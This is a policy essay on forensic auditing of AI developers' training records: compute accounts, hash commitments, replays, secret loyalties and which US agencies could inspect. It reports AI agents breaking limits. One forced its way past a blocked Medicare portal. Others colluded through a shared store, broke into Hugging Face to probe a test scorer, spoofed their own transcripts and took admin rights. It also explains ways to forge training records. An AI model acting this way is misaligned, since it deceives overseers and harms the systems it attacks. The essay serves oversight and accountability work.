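Inspectors would begin by stopping routine deletion, which can destroy evidence unintentionally. Months may also pass before anyone notices a problem. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. A company that kept network logs for only 30 days would by then have had none left from the time of either incident.

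On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operator's limits without instruction. The agencies were the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISSI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies particularly had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

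*When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, lists what a developer should preserve after an incident: the model's parameters, intermediate checkpoints, the agent's environment, network logs, and actions the system rejected. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. Rejected actions are easy to overlook because nothing came of them. For the Medicare model, they could show inspectors how often it had tried to force its way past a blocked page before it succeeded.

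The advice has gaps for an auditor. Companies need to preserve only what they judge necessary to investigate an incident, so a company that has not noticed an incident has no reason to preserve anything. The agencies also treat a model's actions as instructed if somebody has deliberately given it a hidden behaviour (a backdoor), so a model with a secret loyalty would fall outside their definition. A preservation order from an audit body should therefore cover every run that contributed to the model, including those the company considers irrelevant.

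Inspectors could copy the smaller records on the first day and take hashes of the larger files. They would also have someone switch off automatic deletion in front of them. The work would go faster if companies kept their logs in similar formats. NIST may help. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency might extend its guidance on log management to events in a model's life cycle and to forensic evidence.

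### The declaration and the family tree

The company would then declare its training runs. For each run, it would give the dates, the starting checkpoint, the data, the code version, the graders, the number of chips and the total computation. It would also have to list failed and abandoned runs, because they used chips too and because a company could call a run abandoned but keep the model it produced.

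Inspectors can use the declaration to draw a family tree of checkpoints. Suppose a developer pretrains a model and makes two copies. One team trains its copy to answer customers, and another trains its copy to find security flaws. If the security model writes practice problems for the customer model, which is then released, both models have shaped the released one, although its parameters come from only one copy. The tree therefore has to record which models supplied training data as well as which checkpoints engineers started from.

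This kind of inheritance can be hard to detect from outside. The model behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release. The outside researchers who investigated the attack could not examine whether the model had contributed indirectly to OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data.

Inspectors can test parts of the checkpoint tree by comparing files. After a short round of training, a model's parameters usually remain close to those it started with, while two models trained separately from random starting values differ almost everywhere. A checkpoint that resembles none of its supposed ancestors needs an explanation, as does a sudden jump between neighbouring checkpoints, which may mean that someone left out a stage of training or joined the records of two different runs.

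### Matching the records

Writing a false entry in one record is easy, but hiding it from investigators requires making several other records agree with it. Different teams keep these records for their own purposes, and some copies are outside the company.

| Record | What inspectors compare it with | A mismatch they would ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | The dates and chips of the declared runs | A nine-day job on 4,000 chips that has no owner |
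| Data manifests, which list the files in each dataset | The files that the training code opened, and contracts with suppliers | A batch of examples with no known source |
| Code changes | The version of the code in the declaration | An edit to a grader that someone reversed a week later |
| Reward definitions | Scores in the transcripts of attempts | High scores for a method that the written rules forbid |
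| Purchases | Chips, electricity and rented servers in the declaration | A cloud company's invoice that matches no declared run |

For the Medicare model, inspectors would find the version of each grader used in June. They would then collect transcripts in which a website had refused the model access, and compare the scores for attempts where it gave up with the scores for attempts where it got around the refusal. If the model had scored higher when it got around the refusal, the grading would be a likely cause of the behavior. If the scores were the same, inspectors would look next at the training data and at earlier rounds of training.

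Purchase records, like the electricity records in South Africa, are useful because people kept them to run a business and not to satisfy an inspector. But they lack detail. An invoice for rented chips shows that the company paid for computation, but not what it computed.

### Staff interviews and the list of discrepancies

Inspectors should study the records before questioning staff, so that they can ask about a particular job or edit. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees to check the parts of a declaration that describe their own work. An engineer who knows of no violation may still notice that a run is missing or a date is wrong. Data-centre technicians, accountants and purchasing staff may know about chips that researchers never mention.

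The same paper proposes that all relevant employees regularly visit a building the verifier controls, and that everyone stay equally long so the employer cannot tell who revealed something. This would work well at a company where many people had seen the violation. But if three loyal executives had arranged it alone, inspectors could interview everyone else and learn nothing about it.

After the interviews, inspectors would list every remaining discrepancy, noting which records disagree, how the company explains it, and what further evidence could settle it. Even an honest developer's list would be long, because engineers mislabel jobs, restart crashed runs under new names and forget to record small experiments. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on items that could conceal something important. A job with no known owner that used a thousand chips for a week deserves more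 attention than a hundred unlabelled jobs that each ran for a minute, unless one of those short jobs changed the model that the company released.

### A compute account

Inspectors can look for large undeclared runs by comparing what a developer's chips could have done with what it has declared. Suppose a company had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each can perform up to about 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. The share of its top speed that goes into useful work is its utilisation, and 40 per cent is a plausible figure for a large run:

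operations = chips × top speed × utilisation × seconds

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

If the company has declared 2 × 10^26 operations, 1.1 × 10^26 remain unexplained. That exceeds the 10^26 threshold in several laws and bills, so the company could have trained a second frontier model without declaring it. But if utilisation was 30 per cent, the chips performed only 2.3 × 10^26 operations, and about 0.3 × 10^26 remain unexplained. If it was 26 per cent, the declared training accounts for all the operations.

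Baker and colleagues write that chip utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work, the hardware and the software, though about 50 per cent is common in training. A company could therefore explain away enough computing to train a frontier model by saying, perhaps truthfully, that its chips had run less efficiently than inspectors assumed.

Better measurements would narrow the range. Training software normally records how many tokens it processes each second. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so inspectors can calculate the run's daily utilisation and check the declared total of operations. A model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, would need about 2 × 10^26 operations to train on 33 trillion tokens. If inspectors distrust the speed in the logs, they can rerun a short part of the training on the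 same chips and time it.

Inspectors would also have to account for everything else the chips did. Tests, small experiments and answers to customers use computation, and some chips are always idle or under repair. Software often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model needs. An H100 can work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so an inspector who assumed 16 bits could miss half of the computer's capacity.

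Electricity meters provide a check that does not depend on the company's software, since busy chips draw more power than idle ones. Converting power into operations is difficult because the ratio depends on the type of calculation, the cooling and the age of the chips. Meta noticed that the training speed of its Llama 3 model varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could model the relationship fairly closely for a known type of work, but describe several parts of the method as unsolved.

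It may help to count time instead of operations. The cluster had 216 million chip-hours available in those 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run needed about 140 million, which leaves enough to run all 100,000 chips for another month. Inspectors could then ask what that month of computing was used for, which many engineers should know and several sets of logs should show.

A company might also hide a run by overstating how much computation its declared runs used. It could claim to have done the same work twice, or add calculations to the code without ever running them. Inspectors would have to check the declared runs themselves to detect this. They also could not use a compute account to find a small run. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster could perform 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes, and a round of training that size could change a model's behaviour a great deal.

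### Commitments and replays

Inspectors who arrive after an incident cannot easily tell whether someone has since rewritten the records. Hash commitments made during training reduce this problem. At regular intervals, the developer's software calculates hashes of the latest checkpoint, the most recent training data and the code, and sends them to the audit body, which stores them with the date. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the model, but the audit body can later use them to check whether any file the developer supplies matches the original.

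A cryptographic commitment proves that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It could settle whether a safety test came before an internal launch, if the company committed to the results at the time. But a company can also commit to a false record, so inspectors still need to check that the recorded data and code produced the checkpoints.

Inspectors can check how a model was trained by replaying part of the training. They load one checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Computer scientists proposed this in 2021 as a way for someone to prove they had trained a model, and called it proof-of-learning. Others then found ways to forge the evidence. In 2023 a successor called proof-of-training-data added defences. For example, the developer has to start from verifiably random parameters and use the data in a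 verifiably random order, which stops it from arranging the data to produce a result chosen in advance. Inspectors can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on.

Experiments on these ideas were still limited when Baker and colleagues reviewed them in 2025. The defences work against known tricks, but nobody has proved that no others exist. A dishonest developer might, for instance, submit "training" code that overwrites the parameters with values hidden in the data. Inspectors could require the code to have the normal structure of a training program, but they would then have to read it carefully.

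Replaying a whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would choose segments at random. If someone has tampered with a share *p* of the segments and inspectors replay *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 300 replays, inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching tampering in 1 per cent of segments. If only 0.1 per cent were tampered with, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 replays to reach 95 per cent. For a run of 10,000 equal segments that occupied a whole cluster for 90 days, 300 replays would take the same cluster 2.7 days. 3,000 replays would take 27 days, and a company could reasonably object to giving up its chips for that long.

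The formula assumes that inspectors choose the segments after the company has committed to its records, and that the company cannot predict the choice. It also assumes that a replay always exposes a false segment and never flags a genuine one. Someone who joined the records of two separate runs would leave only one false transition, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. To catch it, inspectors would need a test that takes little compute and can be run on every transition, such as looking for abrupt changes in the parameters. Replays also cannot detect segments that the company left out of the record.

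A replay of training rarely matches the original run exactly, even when the developer is honest. Computers round the results of most calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. When thousands of chips work in parallel, that order can vary between runs, and the small differences can grow as training continues. Inspectors would therefore have to allow some deviation, which would give a dishonest developer a little room to cheat undetected. In the experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating, but it is uncertain whether this holds for the largest training runs.

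Reinforcement learning is harder to replay. The model creates much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand. If the tasks involved live websites, such as the Medicare portal, those sites may have changed since. Inspectors can use stored transcripts to replay how the software updated the model, but they can't replay the model's original interactions with the sites.

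They could give the model the same task in a copy of the portal, but it might behave differently each time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this variability among the obstacles to forensic work that participants raised at a NIST workshop. For example, a model that breaks in on average once every 50 runs would have about a 36 per cent chance of not breaking in during any of 50 runs.

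### Looking for a secret loyalty

Tests of a model's answers can miss a secret loyalty. Inspectors can also look for one in training records, but this is hard because someone might create one with a few thousand examples in a late round of training. Those examples would take far too little compute to show up in an account of the developer's compute use.

If those examples are still in the data manifest, a replay will succeed because the model did learn from the recorded data, so inspectors would have to recognise the examples for what they are. If somebody has removed them from the manifest, a replay of the segment that used them should fail, but a random sample of a long run will probably miss that segment. Late rounds of training are usually much shorter than pretraining, so inspectors could replay all of them where the method allows it and sample the rest of the training at random.

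Baker and colleagues suggest checking the data itself by asking the developer to trace a random sample to its sources, such as a public dataset, a supplier, or the program that generated the examples. Inspectors could also compare the statistics of the text with those of ordinary data, or have another model search it for anything odd. None of these methods is reliable yet. For example, someone could plant examples on public websites before the developer collects them, and the company's records would still be accurate.

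Inspectors may do better by checking who was able to add data or edit graders in the last months of training, and looking for changes that no colleague reviewed. Even if they found nothing suspicious, they could not rule out that the model has a secret loyalty.

### The Hugging Face breach

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can reconstruct from good records in a short time. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that the specified flaw cannot be exploited in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all installed software through a shared store called Artifactory, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

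METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records.

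OpenAI also investigated, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' messages in Artifactory back to May and describes how they caused an outage there in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It received a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset, and it could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI set the dates the team could examine, agreed seven questions with it, and could remove non-public information from the report. One removed passage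 concerned how the deactivated model had been trained and used.

Even so, the team changed the explanation of the attack. It found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, whereas the original account, as The Decoder summarised it, was that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags within hours, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

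The team also tested whether its evidence was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents whose transcripts it had collected wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The method worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records. An audit body could use it to check whether a company had declared all its runs.

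OpenAI's first selection contained only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the third visit, with the larger collection, the researchers discovered that PHASEONE, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was usually the name of an agent that had directed hundreds of others. Inspectors who accept a company's selection of relevant files could make such a mistake without finding out.

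Part of the record was missing because the agents' virtual machines had reset and wiped it. Other records were false because agents had found a way to run one command while their transcript displayed another. The team found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST. The cases it found were all small and obvious experiments, but the team could not rule out better forgeries. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the message store by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it, though the team thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages.

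The researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents read the transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view, and one failed to make clear that an attacker had given malicious code a harmless description. The researchers did not catch any of them lying but were not confident they would have noticed. The October guidance from NIST and its partners sensibly recommends having humans verify the key facts and using models from a different family for cross-checks.

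The team was not allowed to investigate how training had produced the behaviour. It therefore could not follow up when an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. An audit body could compare those agents' scores with those of agents that worked alone. If the agents that shared messages had scored higher, training would have encouraged the habit, and other models from the same branch of the family tree might have it too. The Decoder reported that in late July, just before the investigation began, METR had called on companies to log such incidents systematically and have the causes of the most serious ones traced back into training, ideally by independent researchers.

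### Records written by agents, missing logs and work done elsewhere

Agents write a growing share of the code, experiment notes and summaries inside AI companies, so inspectors will depend more on records that may have been written by the agent under investigation. Inspectors should prefer logs that the agent could not access. A network gateway can record every connection an agent makes, whatever its transcript contains, and the organisation at the other end has its own logs. TechRadar's contributor recommends treating an agent's account of itself as "just a claim". He has a commercial interest because he sells security services, but the spoofed transcripts support his advice.

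Missing logs are a more ordinary problem. If a checkpoint is missing but the data, code and previous checkpoint survive, inspectors can resume training from the previous checkpoint and get something close to the missing one. If the data is missing too, they may be able to establish only that the model changed between two dates. They could test the versions before and after to see what changed, and ask the people who worked on the model, but they could not reconstruct the training that caused the change.

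A compute account covers only the chips that inspectors know about. A developer might train partly in a rented data centre abroad, or start from another company's published model. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, which could reveal a large hidden cluster. A few hundred rented chips would be much harder to find, although an invoice or an employee might lead inspectors to them.

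Developers also buy training data and graders from contractors, who may use other companies' models to produce them. The developer's records may contain only a delivery date, a price and the finished files. Unless inspectors can also question the contractor, they may learn when a set of examples reached the model but not who wrote them or why.

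## Which agencies would take part, and who would control them

A unit that reconstructs training histories needs people who can read training code, trace invoices, question engineers and keep out spies. No single US agency has staff with all these skills. The government could borrow or transfer people from several agencies, but each agency has its own interests in AI and its own relations with the developers.

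### CAISSI and its taskforce

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has the most relevant technical experience. Its full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it is part of NIST. In slides from March, NIST (2026) describes how CAISSI tests models' skill at hacking, chemistry and biology, and how easily an outsider can hijack an agent. CAISSI has also published research on how agents cheat in tests, which resembles what went wrong in the attack on Hugging Face.

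Developers give CAISSI access under voluntary agreements. In March it had three such agreements with frontier developers, which let it examine models before and after release and try to break their safeguards. In May NIST (2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and CAISSI can test them in classified facilities. Its staff would therefore know how to run an experimental model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. As NIST describes them, however, the agreements cover testing models and sharing the results. They give CAISSI no general right to read a developer's logs or question the developer's staff.

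CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members in November 2024 as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. They lend specialists and equipment for joint tests because, for example, only people with access to classified weapons data can judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear bomb would work.

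TRAINS is the closest existing model for a multi-agency audit unit. But its members still work for their own agencies, which could call them back in a crisis, as happened to the Iraq Survey Group.

### Ten million dollars a year

CAISSI is poorly equipped to take on more work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

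Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could now soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

The centre's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the centre's. The institute is part of Britain's science and technology department and grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Like the centre, it has no right of entry and relies on developers' consent.

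The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISSI at least $84 million a year, and earlier proposed a staff of 184. Those figures work out to about $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs. At that rate, CAISSI's current budget would pay for 22 people. The America First Policy Institute, which has close ties to the Trump administration, has suggested between $50 million and $100 million.

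An audit body would need more than that for its field teams alone. METR has six people at Anthropic. If the audit body placed that many at each of five developers, the 30 inspectors would cost almost $14 million a year.

The think tank also wants CAISSI to station staff inside the companies and to sign contracts that support their safety research, for example by subsidising its computing. An audit body could also station staff there, but it should not fund the research, because its inspectors would then be judging work that their own employer had paid for.

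### The NSA, CISA, the laboratories and the FTC

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In 2023 it opened an AI Security Center to help defend American AI systems. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. NSA specialists could help auditors detect forged logs or trace an agent's movements through a network.

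The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it might want to use what it learned from developers in its own operations. It also works in secret, and the rules can end up secret too. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials told a few companies in August that the government would not publish the framework for the voluntary reviews set up by the June order. Some in the industry worried that companies not briefed on the framework would not take part because they knew too little about it.

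CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps companies that hackers have attacked. Its investigators could reconstruct a break-in by an AI agent, and many companies already know whom to call there. CISA can order civilian agencies to secure their systems but usually has to persuade private companies to do so. It also lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

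The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, with some of the world's fastest supercomputers and many scientists who hold security clearances. The laboratories could replay parts of a training run or store sensitive evidence. But they also work with AI companies, so a laboratory could end up inspecting one of its partners. FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025) describes the Genesis Mission, which uses the laboratories, federal data and private businesses to train scientific models.

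Unlike these agencies, the FTC has lawyers and investigators who can demand a company's records, but it has few people who could interpret a training log. It could contribute its lawyers to an audit body, and the other agencies could supply the technical staff.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new group to coordinate this work. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that he previously headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and was a federal prosecutor in New York. His three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. According to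 CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force's main task is to write a report. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the group's charter, says the Force will review AI risks and how the government learns about hacks and other incidents. It is supposed to recommend improvements under existing law and leave risk management mainly to the industry. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force will consider whether developers should be legally required to notify the government of breaches. The report will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation.

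The Force first met on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the meeting formally established it for 120 days, which would end on 12 February 2027. It also has 120 days to submit its report. Its charter lets the government extend the work or hand it to an agency, and either decision would be a natural time to create a permanent body.

At the meeting, the task force set up three committees. Michael's committee will create ways for developers to warn the government about breaches and other problems, Kupor's will deal with critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's will deal with law enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, will lead a study of AI's risks. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

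Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also run a working group on the White House accord of 29 September, in which six technology companies promised internal controls and outside audits. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* pointed out that nothing published when Trump announced the Force gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The Force has since taken charge of the accord's timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, and will aim to have a committee of each board review compliance. The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law.

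Kupor has suggested that the government should check such promises itself. In an October interview reported by MeriTalk, he said officials were "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work. But the leaders of the Force are all senior officials with other demanding jobs, so they would need a staff of investigators to examine records such as developers' scheduling logs. The government has not announced such a staff.

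It is also unclear which department would be in charge. The June order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in the lead on frontier models and gave Commerce, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. The Institute for Progress wants Commerce to lead. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a June dispute in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while allies of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. If a law named one lead agency, the audit body would not depend on who was winning such a dispute.

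### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, set enforcement priorities and deal with Clayton's group (National Law Review, 2026). Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The memorandum mentions companies that commit fraud or other crimes, as well as foreign governments and criminal gangs that misuse AI.

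When the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before opening an AI investigation, bringing charges or settling a case. An article by lawyers predicts that this will slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. An audit body that found evidence of a crime might therefore have to wait for prosecutors to act.

The task force also takes over the work of a group that the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws in court, and it will advise on how to avoid "burdensome regulation". It could be defending developers from a state's rules while deciding whether to prosecute one of those developers.

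### A unit built from these agencies

A plausible audit body would have a permanent core that hires its own staff, and would borrow specialists for particular jobs.

| Function | Where the people could come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A director whom the Senate confirms for a fixed term | The president might still dismiss the director early |
| Training specialists | CAISSI, the Energy Department's laboratories and new recruits | Developers pay several times as much |
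| Network investigators | CISA, with help from the NSA | The NSA has its own uses for what it would learn |
| Forensic accountants | The SEC and the Commerce office that controls chip exports | Few of them can convert invoices into computing power |
| Counter-intelligence | The FBI, or the Pentagon agency that checks security at defence contractors | The FBI also investigates crimes, and the Pentagon buys AI from developers |
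| Lawyers | The body's own staff, with some from the FTC | They must keep inspections separate from prosecutions |

The accountants would check the purchases in the compute account and trace payments to contractors who supplied data. The training specialists would then tell the accountants which unexplained purchases were large enough to matter.

Counter-intelligence officers would vet the body's staff, protect its files and look for signs that a foreign government had placed someone inside a developer. The Institute for Progress recommends that the FBI, NSA and CIA work together to protect AI companies from espionage. The CIA's role would have to be small because US law bars it from police work and internal security, but it could share what it learned abroad.

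An audit body could receive intelligence but give none, as Amorim's panel proposed for Iraq, with exceptions for crimes and foreign theft. NSA employees on loan to the body could then help examine a model's hacking skills without taking its methods back to their own agency.

### Safety inspectors and prosecutors

Suppose an inspector asks an engineer why nobody stopped an AI agent that was attacking a website. The engineer might answer that she saw the alert, assumed it was a false alarm and went home. Her answer would be very useful for preventing the next incident, but a prosecutor might also use it against her or the company. If an FBI agent were taking notes, she would probably ask for a lawyer before answering.

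The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it specifically mentions AI agents. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so an engineer whose agent unexpectedly broke into a computer would probably not be guilty, but she might not want to risk prison by relying on that.

Aviation has dealt with this problem by dividing the work. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The FBI takes the lead if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chairman, concludes that someone may have caused a crash deliberately. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise a pilot for an accidental violation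 that the pilot reported to NASA within ten days.

An AI audit body could not copy all of this. It would also check whether companies obeyed the law, so it could hardly promise that its findings would have no consequences. But it could keep criminal investigators off its teams and publish a short list of conduct it would refer to prosecutors, which might include lying to inspectors, destroying records and deliberately training a secret loyalty into a model. An engineer who had misread an alert would then know that she could admit it without being referred to prosecutors.

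Separation also has drawbacks. In August 2001, FBI officials told one of the bureau's criminal investigators that he could not help search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, because the information about him came from intelligence work. Two weeks later, Mihdhar helped hijack one of the planes used in the 11 September attacks. The 9/11 Commission found that officials had misunderstood the rules on sharing information. An audit body would therefore need simple rules for sharing information, and one named official, such as its chief lawyer, should decide quickly whether to refer a case.

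### Four possible homes

The Commerce Department would be the easiest place to put an auditing body. CAISSI is already there, companies are used to dealing with it, and the FRONTIER Act would put its new Under Secretary for AI Security there too. But Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and CAISSI's priorities include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 it abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new agency, the NRC.

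Moving inspectors into CAISI could also damage the work it does now. Developers lend it models with the safeguards removed, partly because it cannot punish them. If the same office could enter their buildings and report violations, they might share much less voluntarily. Commerce could reduce this risk by keeping the testers and the inspectors in separate offices.

An intelligence agency would offer secure buildings, cleared staff and long experience in uncovering what people hide. However, its parent department might depend on the models it inspected. The NSA, for example, is part of the Pentagon, which in May announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. A memorandum Trump signed in June requires agencies to ensure that AI systems the armed forces depend on cannot be disabled or modified without prior approval (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). If NSA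 inspectors found a dangerous fault in such a model, the Pentagon might prefer to keep using the model.

The same memorandum called for a partnership between frontier developers and national security agencies by October, to share intelligence on threats and test models together, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. This is a sensible way to defend companies from spies, but it would make the agencies the developers' partners as well as their inspectors. Anthropic was not among the eight companies in the May announcement, and it might doubt that Pentagon inspectors would treat it the same way they would treat a supplier.

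Congress could also create an independent commission like the SEC or the NRC, with several members serving overlapping terms and a limit on how many can come from one party. Clayton has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples of how regulators and industry can work out ways to manage risk together. A commission usually votes in public, and members who disagree can publish their reasons, so it would be hard for a majority to hide a finding.

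Commissions have become less independent of the president. In 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members and a member of the NRC without accusing any of them of misconduct. He also ordered independent agencies to submit major rules for White House review. If a president removes every commissioner likely to disagree, no one is left to publish a dissent. FTC chairman Ferguson now reports to Trump through the Super Intelligence Force. A commission might still be harder to control than a single director, since the president would have to remove several people and the public would notice.

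The fourth option is a body that answers to Congress, which has attracted support because of a problem that the other three share.

### Who would look for loyalty to the president

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* argues that the executive branch is the wrong body to look for some secret loyalties. Federal agencies have good reason to look for a model that secretly serves its developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president or another official who controls them. Every government institution now equipped to test frontier models belongs to the executive branch.

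The executive also has a great deal of influence over developers because it buys their products, decides whether companies can export chips, enforces competition law and approves software for government use. A company might adjust its model to please officials without being asked. An agency that tests models could also use the tests to show a company which answers it prefers. The commentary cites the Biden White House's pressure on social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and did not decide the question.

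The commentary gives no example of a government planting a secret loyalty, and its argument rests on incentives. Those incentives are real, though, and a secret loyalty would be hard to detect from outside. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that succeeded had the model's parameters and training data, while the team that could only question the model failed. Outside researchers testing a released product would have the same limited access as the team that failed.

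Some people told the Associated Press that bringing CAISSI closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is reasonable, because a tiny office without a permanent director has little independence worth protecting if it cannot do its job. Developers may also respond faster to an inspector who has the president's attention. A well-funded unit in the White House might find more careless graders and missed safety tests than an underfunded one outside it. But it would be badly placed to report that a model favoured the president, and he could withdraw its funding if it did.

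The foundation proposes that Congress create a new evaluator or use the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. The foundation wants the evaluator to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones, and to publish the results where possible. It thinks developers might welcome this, because a company under political pressure to build in a hidden loyalty could reply that inspectors would catch it.

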